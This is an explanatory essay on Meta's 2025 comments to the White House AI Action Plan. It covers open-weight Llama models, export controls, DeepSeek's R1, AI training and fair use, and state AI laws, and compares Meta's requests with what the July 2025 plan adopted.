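# Meta's 2025 submission to the US AI Action Plan and what came of its requests

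## Why the White House asked for comments and what Meta had at stake

In March 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sent the White House its recommendations for American policy on artificial intelligence. The White House had invited public comments for a national plan, which it released that July as "America's AI Action Plan". Meta wanted the government to use its freely downloadable models and not restrict them, to treat AI training on copyrighted works as lawful, and to address the growing number of differing state AI laws.

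### The request for comments

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Biden's main order on AI the same day. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days to produce an action plan for carrying out that policy.

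The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which is part of the White House, began with a request for information, a government notice inviting anyone to send written views before officials draw up a policy. It appeared on 6 February as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) because an office at the foundation handled the paperwork. OSTP suggested about twenty topics, including chips, energy, open source development, intellectual property and export controls. Each respondent could send one submission of up to 15 pages by 15 March.

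Comments like these have almost no legal weight. When an agency writes a binding regulation, it normally has to answer the significant comments it receives, and a court can strike the regulation down if it doesn't. OSTP had no such duty here. It promised only to consider the comments, and the executive order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. The plan itself was only going to be advice, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls it "an advisory document without force of law". Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution. This makes Meta's influence harder to trace, because officials could copy a company's sentence into the plan without crediting the company.

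The law firm Mintz reported an early tally of 8,755 comments in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). The coordinating office NITRD removed duplicates and irrelevant letters before posting the final collection of 10,068. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* (2025) is dated 24 April.

Most of the comments came from private citizens angry about copyright. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to sort the whole collection. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 9,313 comments from individuals, about 93% of the total. Around 95% of these dealt with AI and copyright, and over 90% were very short, negative and without a policy proposal. IFP found 721 filings from organisations that probably did contain proposals. The IAPP worked with 755, the total minus the individuals.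 In all, IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations, of which only 156 concerned open source AI.

Meta opposed nearly everyone else who answered on copyright, and was in a fairly small group on open models. Neither fact helps much in predicting what the drafters would do, since they weren't deciding by majority.

### Llama and Meta's case in 2024

Meta's most direct stake was in Llama, the family of language models that it gave away. Llama models are open-weight, which means that anyone may download and run their weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, contrasts Llama with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights the companies keep private.

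Meta's own term is "open source AI", which it uses loosely. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, also expects the full source code and a detailed account of the training data. Llama 2 is therefore open source AI in Meta's sense but not in the Initiative's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) makes the same point about Llama in general. The licence also has restrictions, such as requiring services with more than 700 million users to get Meta's permission.

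Meta had already defended this practice to the government once. In March 2024 it filed nearly fifty pages in response to questions from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. The NTIA was preparing a report to President Biden on models with widely available weights.

The filing's central argument is about marginal risk. Meta held that officials should consider only the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with older technology or closed models. It used phishing as an example. Criminals wrote fraudulent emails long before language models, the harm happens only when somebody acts on the message, and the best defences, such as better authentication, work no matter who or what wrote it. By this reasoning, restricting models would have serious drawbacks and protect few people.

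Meta next disputed that closed models are safe. It argued that thieves or insiders can steal the weights, and that a company can leak them by accident. After a theft or leak, only the developer knows the model well enough to respond, whereas thousands of outsiders have already tested an open model. Meta cited researchers who tricked its chatbot BlenderBot 2 into remembering misinformation, and said their work helped it make BlenderBot 3 more resistant.

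This is the weaker half of the case. Meta itself conceded that a developer can't patch a model once people have downloaded it, and that a skilled user can remove the safeguards. Outside scrutiny improves the next release but does little about the copies already in circulation. The Foundation for American Innovation made the related point that programmers can read and fix open source code line by line, while a model is an array of "inscrutable numbers".

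The filing also made a geopolitical argument, which has held up better. Meta argued that the most severe risk was that the US would restrict model releases while other countries continued them, and it named Alibaba's Qwen and the Emirati model Falcon among the competitors. Developers would build on whatever models were available, Meta said, and those models might not reflect American values and standards. It noted that the US government had once restricted exports of encryption in web browsers and later rolled back many such restrictions.

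Meta wanted to decide for itself which models to release, and it did not promise to release them all. It had withheld the weights of Audiobox, a voice generator, because of the danger of impersonation, and it told NTIA that publishing a model might sometimes make no business sense as the cost of training runs headed towards a billion dollars. Its first recommendation was to "minimize restrictive limitations on open source AI". It also argued against using the computing power spent on training as a measure of danger, since smaller models could become just as risky.

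Some of the other recommendations would have been awkward to repeat a year later. Meta urged the government to fund and speed up the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created, and to build on the Biden order that Trump later revoked. It also asked for bipartisan federal legislation to keep standards consistent across the country, an earlier, milder version of its 2025 complaint about state laws.

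### Export controls and published weights

Export controls are federal rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. A firm that wants to ship Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, for example, needs permission from the Commerce Department. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could operate under a similar rule for model weights, because it can refuse customers in some countries. Meta could not, because it publishes its weights, and putting a file on a public website exports it everywhere at once. For an open-weight developer, a licence requirement therefore works much like a ban.

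A bill in Congress came close to that idea in May 2024. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), known as the ENFORCE Act, would have let the president require licences for exporting "covered" AI systems, including their weights. Until the Commerce Department wrote a final definition, "covered" meant systems with capabilities that seriously threaten national security, such as making it much easier to build biological weapons or to automate cyberattacks. The definition also included any system that someone "could foreseeably" modify to gain such capabilities, and built-in safeguards did not exempt a system. Both details were bad for Meta because downloadable weights make it easy to modify models and remove their safeguards.

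The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, MeriTalk reported. Meta lobbied against it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which read the lobbying as a tacit admission that Meta meant to publish dangerous models. That reading is a stretch, since a company could just as well oppose the bill because officials would later decide what "covered" means. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

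It had gained a talking point on 1 November 2024, when Reuters published an investigation by Pomfret and Pang (2024), *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, into a Chinese paper from that June. Six researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into "ChatBIT", a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its terms. This was true, but Meta has few ways to enforce its terms on a file that anyone can download.

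China had probably gained little. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT was capable of, and the researchers had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Even the Foundation for American Innovation, which wanted limits on future releases, thought the model unimportant, because the Chinese company DeepSeek already had one that rivalled a much larger Llama. But CNAS quotes Michael McCaul, the committee's chairman, as calling the ENFORCE Act, which he sponsored, necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands".

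The Biden administration put export controls on some model weights in its last week, but not on Meta's. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, confirms that the rule did not cover weights freely available to the public. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that the rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. A stronger Llama would therefore have exempted some of Meta's competitors too.

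Meta still had reason to worry because model weights now had their own entry on the list of controlled exports. Regulators had chosen to exempt published weights, but later regulators could reverse that choice without asking Congress.

The new administration dropped the rule slowly. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced the rescission in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) and told enforcement staff to ignore the rule. A year later GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had never completed the repeal. An investor newsletter by Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reported the formal repeal that December. When Meta wrote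 to the White House in March 2025, the compliance date was still two months away.

### What DeepSeek's R1 changed

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in written steps before it answers. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights under a more permissive licence than Llama's, one that lets anyone use, change and sell them.

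People who argued for restricting American model weights had assumed that the weights contained something China lacked. The Foundation for American Innovation argued the previous November that chip controls would widen the American lead over time, but that publishing the next generation of models could "let China leap-frog to the state of the art overnight". It singled out o1 as a sign of the dangerous capabilities to come. Less than three months later, a Chinese company was giving away a model of about the same standard, which American licensing rules could not prevent.

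CNAS had already asked whether the world should rely on American AI or on increasingly capable open models from China. Competition from such models was still a forecast until R1 came out. Meta could then present Llama as the American alternative to a Chinese model that developers around the world were downloading.

R1 made it much harder to argue that keeping Llama off the internet would keep this kind of capability from Chinese developers. But it left open how much American releases help them, because DeepSeek had caught up with a model that was already a few months old, and it published smaller versions of R1 built on Llama. Someone who feared Chinese AI could also conclude from R1 that Washington should tighten the controls on chips.

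### Copyright suits and state bills

Meta's other two worries had less to do with China, although AI companies tried to link them to it. One was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's permission, such as quoting a few lines of a novel in a review. Courts decide fair use case by case, and in March 2025 they had not settled whether it covers copying whole books to train a model. Authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman had sued Meta in 2023 over the use of their books to train Llama, and the judge had not yet ruled on Meta's fair use defence.

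Meta's 2024 filing had compared generative AI to the camera and the printing press, tools whose users are responsible for what they make. That comparison concerns a model's output, so it doesn't help much with the authors' complaint about what Meta copied to build the tool. In the comments on the AI Action Plan, Mintz found that one AI company called fair use a matter of national security, arguing that Chinese competitors would train on everything regardless. A group of Hollywood actors, directors and writers replied that AI companies could negotiate licences like any other industry.

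State legislation was the newer problem. In its comments, one AI company counted 781 state AI bills, according to Mintz. In 2024, Colorado enacted a law on discrimination by automated systems, and California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic misuse, including misuse of modified copies. Meta opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

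Technology companies wanted preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law. If Congress set a single national rule for labelling AI-generated images and barred the states from adding to it, a stricter California rule would lose its force. An advisory plan can't override state law by itself, so the most the White House could offer was to pressure the states and push for legislation. An organisation of state legislators told OSTP that the states had developed expertise where the federal government had little, and had written bipartisan laws that Congress could use as models.

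## What Meta asked for in March 2025

Meta addressed all of these disputes in its submission, but at first hardly anyone could read it. OpenAI and Google publicised their comments, both dated 13 March. Meta gave its text to Casey Newton, a technology newsletter writer, who quoted from it in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* a few days after the deadline. On 21 March, Mintz noted that the government had not yet published any comments. Just Security's comparison, *US AI Action Plan*, names ten respondents, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but not Meta. The government released all the comments on 24 April, and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarised Meta's requests alongside those of other companies.

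Meta discussed open models first and devoted most of its submission to them. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh that compares companies' comments with the finished plan, calls open models Meta's top priority. Meta also asked for faster permits for data centres, including a new nationwide permit and a simpler process under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, which covers construction that fills wetlands or streams. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also asked for faster permits.

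### No export controls on open models

Meta mainly asked the US government not to restrict open models, and above all not to put export controls on them. Meta wrote that such controls "would take the U.S. out of" the AI race with China. It argued that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies would then set the standard for everyone else and embed "authoritarian values" in the world's technology.

The reasoning is that only a few companies can afford the computing power to train a large model from scratch. When one of them publishes its model, other developers can build on it cheaply, and they design their products and tools around it. If they can't get an American model, they will use a Chinese one. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School study of the comments, quotes Meta's conclusion that controls on open weights would "only serve to weaken U.S.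 interests". Meta also urged the government to support the export of open models, so that American technical standards would spread with them.

Newton complained that Meta and OpenAI were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before it became known. In Meta's case this is true. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had made the company's argument a year earlier in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024): "It's not as if that vacuum is not going to be filled by others". But a good part of Clegg's prediction had since come true with DeepSeek's release of R1.

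A control on American weights would help DeepSeek win users, since every developer outside the United States would have one less free alternative. It would also hurt DeepSeek somewhat, because the company had built some of its smaller R1 models on Llama. But DeepSeek would lose access only to future releases, since no later rule can recall weights that are already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model that anyone with an internet connection can already download.

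How much a control on open models would protect therefore depends on whose open models are ahead. After R1, Meta had the stronger argument about models of that standard. Its case was weaker for future models with new and dangerous abilities, which the ENFORCE Act targeted. Meta opposed controls on open models in general, but requiring licences for a few dangerous ones would hardly stop the US from competing, unless officials defined the category very broadly.

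Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow, made a similar case in The Hill and also warned of a vacuum that Chinese laboratories would fill. He conceded more than Meta did, acknowledging that people could misuse open models and that officials should watch for new risks.

Later events support Meta's forecast about Chinese competition, though they don't show that export policy decided the outcome. By July 2026 the world's leading open-weight model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. American companies may also choose not to publish their best models even if the government leaves them free to do so. Meta itself had meanwhile begun to mix open releases with proprietary ones, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported.

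The point about authoritarian values is harder to assess. Anyone may retrain R1, so a developer who dislikes its answers on Chinese politics can change them. Most developers probably won't bother, so DeepSeek's choices may spread. But users can retrain Llama as well. Newton noted in Platformer that Meta did not mention the researchers who had adapted Llama for the Chinese military, and sarcastically suggested that the model's democratic values might act as a bulwark. That adaptation weakens the idea that an American model brings American values to whoever downloads it.

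### The dispute over "open source"

Newton put Meta's term "open source" in quotation marks because the Open Source Initiative says that Llama's restrictions disqualify it from being called open source. The Initiative also submitted comments to the White House with the Apereo Foundation, asking officials to rely on the Initiative's definition of open source AI (Open Source Initiative, *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan*).

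The definition matters because, if the government told agencies to prefer open source AI, Llama would qualify under Meta's usage but not under the Initiative's.

Llama's licence could also matter under export law. Fortune's *Meta's military push battle for open source AI* (2024) pointed to the rules on encryption software, under which open source code can face export restrictions unless it is "publicly available without restrictions on its further dissemination". Llama is free to download, but its licence has conditions. If officials wrote a similar exemption for AI and read it strictly, Llama might not qualify.

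### Open models in government

Meta's second request was that federal agencies use open models wherever possible. PYMNTS reported that Meta argued these models are more secure, easier to customise and better suited to national security work. An agency can run an open model on its own machines and train it further on its own records, without sending its records or questions to the developer. Meta described this as "secure processing of sensitive data" and mentioned logistics as one use.

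Meta had been preparing for these requests since November 2024, when it opened Llama to American national security agencies. Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) said that Amazon and Microsoft were hosting Llama on secure clouds for governments, and that IBM was bringing it to national security agencies' own data centres. The announcement came days after the Reuters story about the Chinese military. Fortune thought Meta was unlikely to have assembled so many partners in that time, but that the reaction to such stories was part of its motive.

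The security argument is sound but limited, because a closed model isn't necessarily less private. Microsoft and Amazon told the White House that they already offered AI on classified clouds, where an agency's data also stays inside a protected system. An open model adds independence, because the agency keeps a copy that the supplier can't withdraw or change, but the agency or its contractor has to maintain that copy.

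Meta stood to gain influence rather than licence fees from most of this. Fortune identifies influence as the main return on Llama during the years when rivals made more money by selling access to their models. Government use of Llama would also have made it awkward for the government to restrict it as a danger.

### Fair use by executive order

On copyright, Meta asked the administration to declare that training models on "publicly available data" is "unequivocally fair use". Mashable quoted the request in an article that also appeared as Creative Collaboration's *Trump sides with Big Tech in AI copyright debate* (2025). According to Platformer, Meta wanted Trump to make this declaration by executive order.

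A president can't settle the matter by executive order, because an order directs federal agencies and doesn't bind a judge in a private lawsuit, such as the one the authors had brought against Meta. Congress wrote fair use into the Copyright Act, which tells judges to consider four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the work. In *With AI training 'fair use' take, Trump wades into debate*, Whitford and Robertson (2025) expected the question to end up at the Supreme Court.

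An order could still have helped Meta indirectly, by sending government lawyers to support it in court. This is a more realistic use of presidential power than a declaration about the law. The Chamber of Progress, a lobby group that big technology companies support, later made a similar request. It wanted the Justice and Commerce departments to oppose large classes of plaintiffs and to argue against "heavily compounded" damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025).

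The best practical argument for fair use is that models train on too much text for anyone to negotiate with every owner. Sag (2025), in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words); that is roughly the length of 100 million novels. Sag also argues that strict American rules would just move training abroad, since companies could train a model in a more permissive country and then offer it to Americans. Authors Alliance (2025), a group for authors who want their work to circulate widely, also defended fair use as a way to obtain training data.

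Publishers replied that companies could license much of this material and often did. The News/Media Alliance's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), on behalf of more than 2,200 publishers, called for voluntary licensing and transparency. The Association of American Publishers wanted the White House to reject broader fair use claims and condemn training on pirated copies, according to Publishers Weekly's *AAP urges White House to prioritize copyright in AI action plan*. A month later, the association filed a brief against Meta in the authors' lawsuit, calling the existence of a licensing market "indisputable" and listing deals by OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon (Publishers Weekly, *AAP files amicus brief in Meta AI copyright case*, 2025). The association also noted reports that Meta had discussed licences with publishers before it turned to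 pirated books.

Those deals weaken the argument that there is too much material to license. It may be impossible to license the whole web, but a few large publishers control a great many books. Justin Hughes, a law professor at Loyola, similarly told Mashable that paying for every article is difficult but AI companies can still license large collections. The deals don't prove the publishers' legal case, though. Unlicensed training deprives publishers of licence fees only if the law entitles them to charge for training, which the courts had to decide.

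Meta's wording made its request even broader. "Publicly available" covers a newspaper's website, but it could also cover a pirate library that anyone can visit. "Unequivocally" would rule out considering the circumstances of a case. In *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for Big Tech*, Pedigo (2025) objected on behalf of online publishers to a declaration that would make all AI training lawful whatever the facts. Pedigo was criticising the Chamber of Progress, but the objection applies equally to Meta's sentence.

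### Relief from state laws

Meta's position on state rules is less clear. Carvão and colleagues write that Meta "calls for federal preemption", but they quote only a complaint about an "unworkable regulatory environment". PYMNTS reported a warning that differing state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation. In the same article, it said outright that Uber and JPMorgan Chase wanted preemption. Dinesh lists Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but not Meta, as explicitly requesting it.

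These accounts establish Meta's complaint but not what remedy it wanted. None quotes a proposal from Meta for a federal statute, a moratorium on state laws or pressure on the states. Meta may well have favoured preemption, since it had asked for consistent federal legislation in 2024.

Google was much more specific. It asked the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that would affect frontier AI models", the most advanced models. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government that would shield the companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, and named California's SB 1047 as an example of a law it wanted to avoid. These were the requests that made the news, for instance in TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*.

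Meta did have a particular reason to worry about differing state laws because, as with export controls, it can't keep a published file out of one place. The strictest state may in effect decide what Meta can release. But we can't judge which state laws are bad from the cost of complying with them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the White House that state legislatures had begun to address questions of fairness, and that a federal law that only displaced their work would leave those questions unanswered.

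### Meta and its rivals

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all cited DeepSeek as evidence but drew different conclusions. OpenAI argued that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lacked fair use. Newton called it absurd to suggest that America would lose at once if its companies had to pay for data. Meta concluded that the government should not restrict open models. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of its test questions about biological weapons, and wanted the government to be able to test powerful foreign and domestic models quickly.

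Anthropic was also Meta's clearest opponent on exports. It asked for tighter controls on computing power and for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". OpenAI took a position between the two, calling the choice between open and closed models a false one and saying the country needed both. Dinesh is therefore wrong to say that no other leading AI company discussed open models, although Meta wrote far more about them.

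Google agreed with Meta on fair use and also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. All these positions suited the companies that took them. Anthropic, for example, sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, so restrictions on published weights would affect it little.

Newton also searched the submissions for the word "safety". He found it once each in OpenAI's and Google's, only in the name of the AI Safety Institute in Anthropic's, and nowhere in Meta's. (He disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) Counting a word is a crude test, and Anthropic wrote at length about dangerous capabilities under the heading of national security. The result is more significant for Meta, because it had urged the government to fund the institute a year earlier. During that year, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing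 about safety" would not win the AI future.

Carvão and colleagues tried to sort all the comments by outlook. They read 45 submissions closely, including those of 16 large technology companies, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify the full collection. The model gave each comment up to two labels from a list of six, and the researchers corrected some of its mistakes by hand. They discarded 485 comments as unserious, vague or off topic, which left 9,583. In a preliminary check, about 85% of the outlook labels from Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo matched.

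The study places Meta among the "Accelerationists", who want speed and little regulation, and also among the "Open AI Innovators", who favour openly available models and data. OpenAI shares the first label and IBM the second. Both labels fit Meta well, but the categories overlap. The instructions to Gemini listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but also told it to classify comments that stress American leadership in international competition as "National Security Hawk". Meta's case for open models would also qualify for that label, and the study discusses Meta with the hawks, as the member of the group that saw openness as a strength.

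## What the July 2025 plan granted and what it left out

A federal court and the Senate had each acted on a dispute in Meta's submission by the time the White House published its plan on 23 July 2025. In late June a federal judge decided the authors' copyright suit in Meta's favour, though on narrow grounds. Six days later the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws.

### The Kadrey ruling and the moratorium vote

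Vince Chhabria, the judge in Kadrey v. Meta, held that training Llama on thirteen authors' books was fair use on the evidence before him. He considered the use highly transformative, meaning that Meta copied the books for a very different purpose from a reader's. The authors therefore needed good evidence that the copying damaged the market for their books, and they had little. They argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but nobody in the case got it to produce more than about 50 words of any book. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, since their right to charge such fees was the point in dispute.

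Chhabria then said he thought plaintiffs would often win by arguing that a model trained on books lets people flood the market with cheap competing ones. The thirteen authors in this case had barely raised that argument. The ruling bound only them, and it left open a claim that Meta had passed pirated copies on to other users while downloading them. Meta had won without any help from the president, but the next plaintiffs now knew what evidence to bring. Chhabria also expected other cases to come out differently, so his ruling fell far short of the "unequivocally" in Meta's request.

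The moratorium on state laws was part of Trump's budget bill. According to Venzke (2025), *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution*, senators voted 99–1 to remove it in the final hours before Congress passed the bill. Venzke is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes overriding state AI laws. Opposition was somewhat weaker than the margin suggests, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed. Still, members of both parties opposed the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025) names Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee among the chief opponents. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

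### Meta's requests and the plan's text

The table compares Meta's requests with the plan's recommendations, as reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) from the policy archive AGORA. "Granted" means only that the White House adopted the idea as advice to federal agencies, and the advice still had to be carried out.

| Meta's request | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave open models unrestricted | Developers decide whether to release a model; government should support open ones | Granted |
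| No export controls on open models | No recommendation to control weights, but no promise not to | Partly granted |
| Support the export of American open models | Export packages of American chips, models and software, with no special place for open models | Partly granted |
| Have federal agencies use open models wherever possible | A remark that open models suit sensitive data, but no preference for them | Absent |
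| Declare training on public data fair use | Nothing on copyright | Absent |
| Relief from differing state AI laws | A funding condition and a review by the communications regulator, but no preemption | Partly granted |
| Faster permits for data centres | Exemptions from environmental review, faster procedures, federal land, and a possible nationwide permit | Granted |

### Open models

Meta did best on its main request. The plan has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", with five recommended actions:

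- Officials should work with industry to create a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can buy it in small amounts instead of signing long contracts with the big cloud companies.
- The government should get technology companies to offer researchers more computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that shares such resources.
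- It should turn that pilot into a lasting operation that can serve more researchers.
- OSTP should publish a new strategic plan for federal AI research.
- The NTIA, the agency that Meta had lobbied in 2024, should bring companies and others together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

Only the last of these is specifically about open models. The rest would help people who can't afford much computing power, some of whom would probably build on Llama, but Meta itself has little need of that help. The introduction to the list matters more to Meta. There the plan states that the decision to release an open or closed model is "fundamentally up to the developer", which protected Meta's freedom to publish Llama or to stop publishing it.

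The plan also avoids the dispute over Meta's use of "open source". It uses "open-source and open-weight" throughout and describes both as models that anyone in the world can download and modify. Llama fits that description whether or not its licence meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

The plan supports open models for reasons close to Meta's. It backs them in the hope that they will become global standards "founded on American values", and because many businesses and governments have data they cannot send to the developer of a closed model. But it does not conclude, as Meta did, that agencies should prefer open models. It recommends a procurement "toolbox" from which any agency could choose among several models and customise them. The toolbox could include Llama alongside its closed competitors.

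Meta had asked the government to reject export controls on open models. The plan does not recommend controls on model weights, but it does not reject them either. It recommends stricter enforcement of the export controls on advanced chips and new controls on components of chip-making machines. It also calls for agreements with allies on controls for the "AI tech stack", which it defines elsewhere as hardware, models, software, applications and standards. A later official could therefore propose controls on models without contradicting the plan.

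It's also doubtful how much the five actions could do against Chinese competition. The Institute for Progress (2025), in its own submission, reported that developers had downloaded Meta's models about 30 million times in the previous month and DeepSeek's about 15 million times. It warned that most users can easily switch models, and that public goods such as open datasets also help foreign developers. It proposed making American models more reliable and offering prizes for new ones, but the plan did not include the prizes.

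### Silence on copyright

The plan never mentions copyright. According to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025), "intellectual property" appears once, in a passage on protecting American AI companies from security threats. There it refers to the companies' own intellectual property.

*The White House's AI Action Plan*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, called the plan's silence "conspicuous" and suggested, plausibly, that it might reflect the limits of executive power. The Association of American Publishers was pleased that the plan did not reduce copyright protection, as some technology companies had wanted it to.

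Trump was less cautious when he presented the plan that afternoon. In Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, he said nobody could run a successful AI programme while paying for "every single article, book, or anything else that you've read". He compared training to a person learning from a book, and added that China wasn't paying. He ruled out copying or plagiarising an article.

Trump's remarks matched Meta's position in substance and in some ways went further, because he spoke of any article or book, whereas Meta had asked about "publicly available data". But the speech changed no rule and instructed no agency. Publishers Weekly reported that administration officials then told Politico the courts should decide the fair use question.

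In the transcript, Trump also called for "a single federal standard" and "not 50 different states regulating this industry of the future". The remark makes sense only as a complaint about state AI laws. Publishers Weekly took it to be about copyright, but copyright is already federal law.

### Pressure on the states

After losing in the Senate, the White House turned to what federal agencies could do by themselves. The plan recommends that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, work with agencies that have "AI-related discretionary funding programs". Those agencies would consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit its funding if its rules might make the money less effective. For example, if a state applied for a grant to introduce AI in its hospitals but required a lengthy audit of every such system, the agency might give it less money.

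The plan also asks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's work under the Communications Act of 1934, but says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It does not define "prudent". Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Bloomberg Government that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination would probably not qualify. It was harder to predict how officials would treat narrower laws like Tennessee's.

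None of this preempts state law. Colorado, for example, could give up the grant money and keep its law, and companies like Meta would still have to comply. The funding condition helps them only if it leads states to repeal laws or not to pass them. Under the plan, the FCC would study the question, and it may well find that it has no power to act.

Venzke argued that the funding condition could violate the Constitution. The federal government may attach conditions to the money it gives states only if it states them clearly beforehand and they relate to the purpose of the funding. Agencies would break the first rule by applying the condition to grants that states had already accepted, and the second by counting broadband or school technology as "AI-related" and withholding that money over an unrelated AI law.

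These objections depend on how broadly agencies read the plan. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI told Bloomberg Government that a condition on genuinely AI-related funding would be "pretty narrow", but that a wider reading would make it "a much larger cudgel". Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, expected conditions on new money for data centres and power plants to survive a challenge. Narrower conditions are therefore more likely to stand up in court, but they put less pressure on states.

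The case for FCC preemption is weaker. The commission regulates telephone lines, radio spectrum, broadcasting and cable television, and no precedent gives it direct authority over AI. Venzke acknowledged that some courts have let a federal policy of not regulating a service override state law, but only where the service was inseparable from something the FCC does regulate, such as telephone calls over the internet. Goodman thought the commission might have some authority over labels on AI-generated television election ads, a small part of what the states were doing.

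More than 140 groups, including unions and artists' organisations, wrote to Trump to oppose this part of the plan, according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s AI Action Plan targets states with ‘burdensome’ regulations*. One organiser called it a "zombie AI moratorium". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, defended it as a way to discourage a costly patchwork of rules, but thought Congress still had to consider a moratorium or formal preemption.

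In his speech, Trump went further than his own plan by asking for a federal standard that "supersedes all states", because otherwise "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". That is a fairly good description of Meta's difficulty with published weights. What the administration tried next was closer to the speech than to the plan.

### What Meta had not requested

Accounts of Meta's submission mention no request for the government to test advanced models, but the plan has a section on it. The plan warns that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluate such systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Anthropic had asked for such testing, as had the Institute for Progress,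 which wanted the AI Safety Institute to concentrate on national security. Meta was not necessarily opposed, since it had urged the government in 2024 to fund the AI Safety Institute, and the plan does not make the tests compulsory.

The plan does not say what happens if a model does badly in testing. Finding a dangerous ability in an open model is only useful before release, but the plan does not require a test by then or a delay if the result is alarming. The Institute for Progress had been clearer, supporting open models except those with abilities that strongly favour attackers. The White House included both the freedom to release that Meta wanted and the testing that Meta's critics wanted, but did not decide which should prevail if they conflict.

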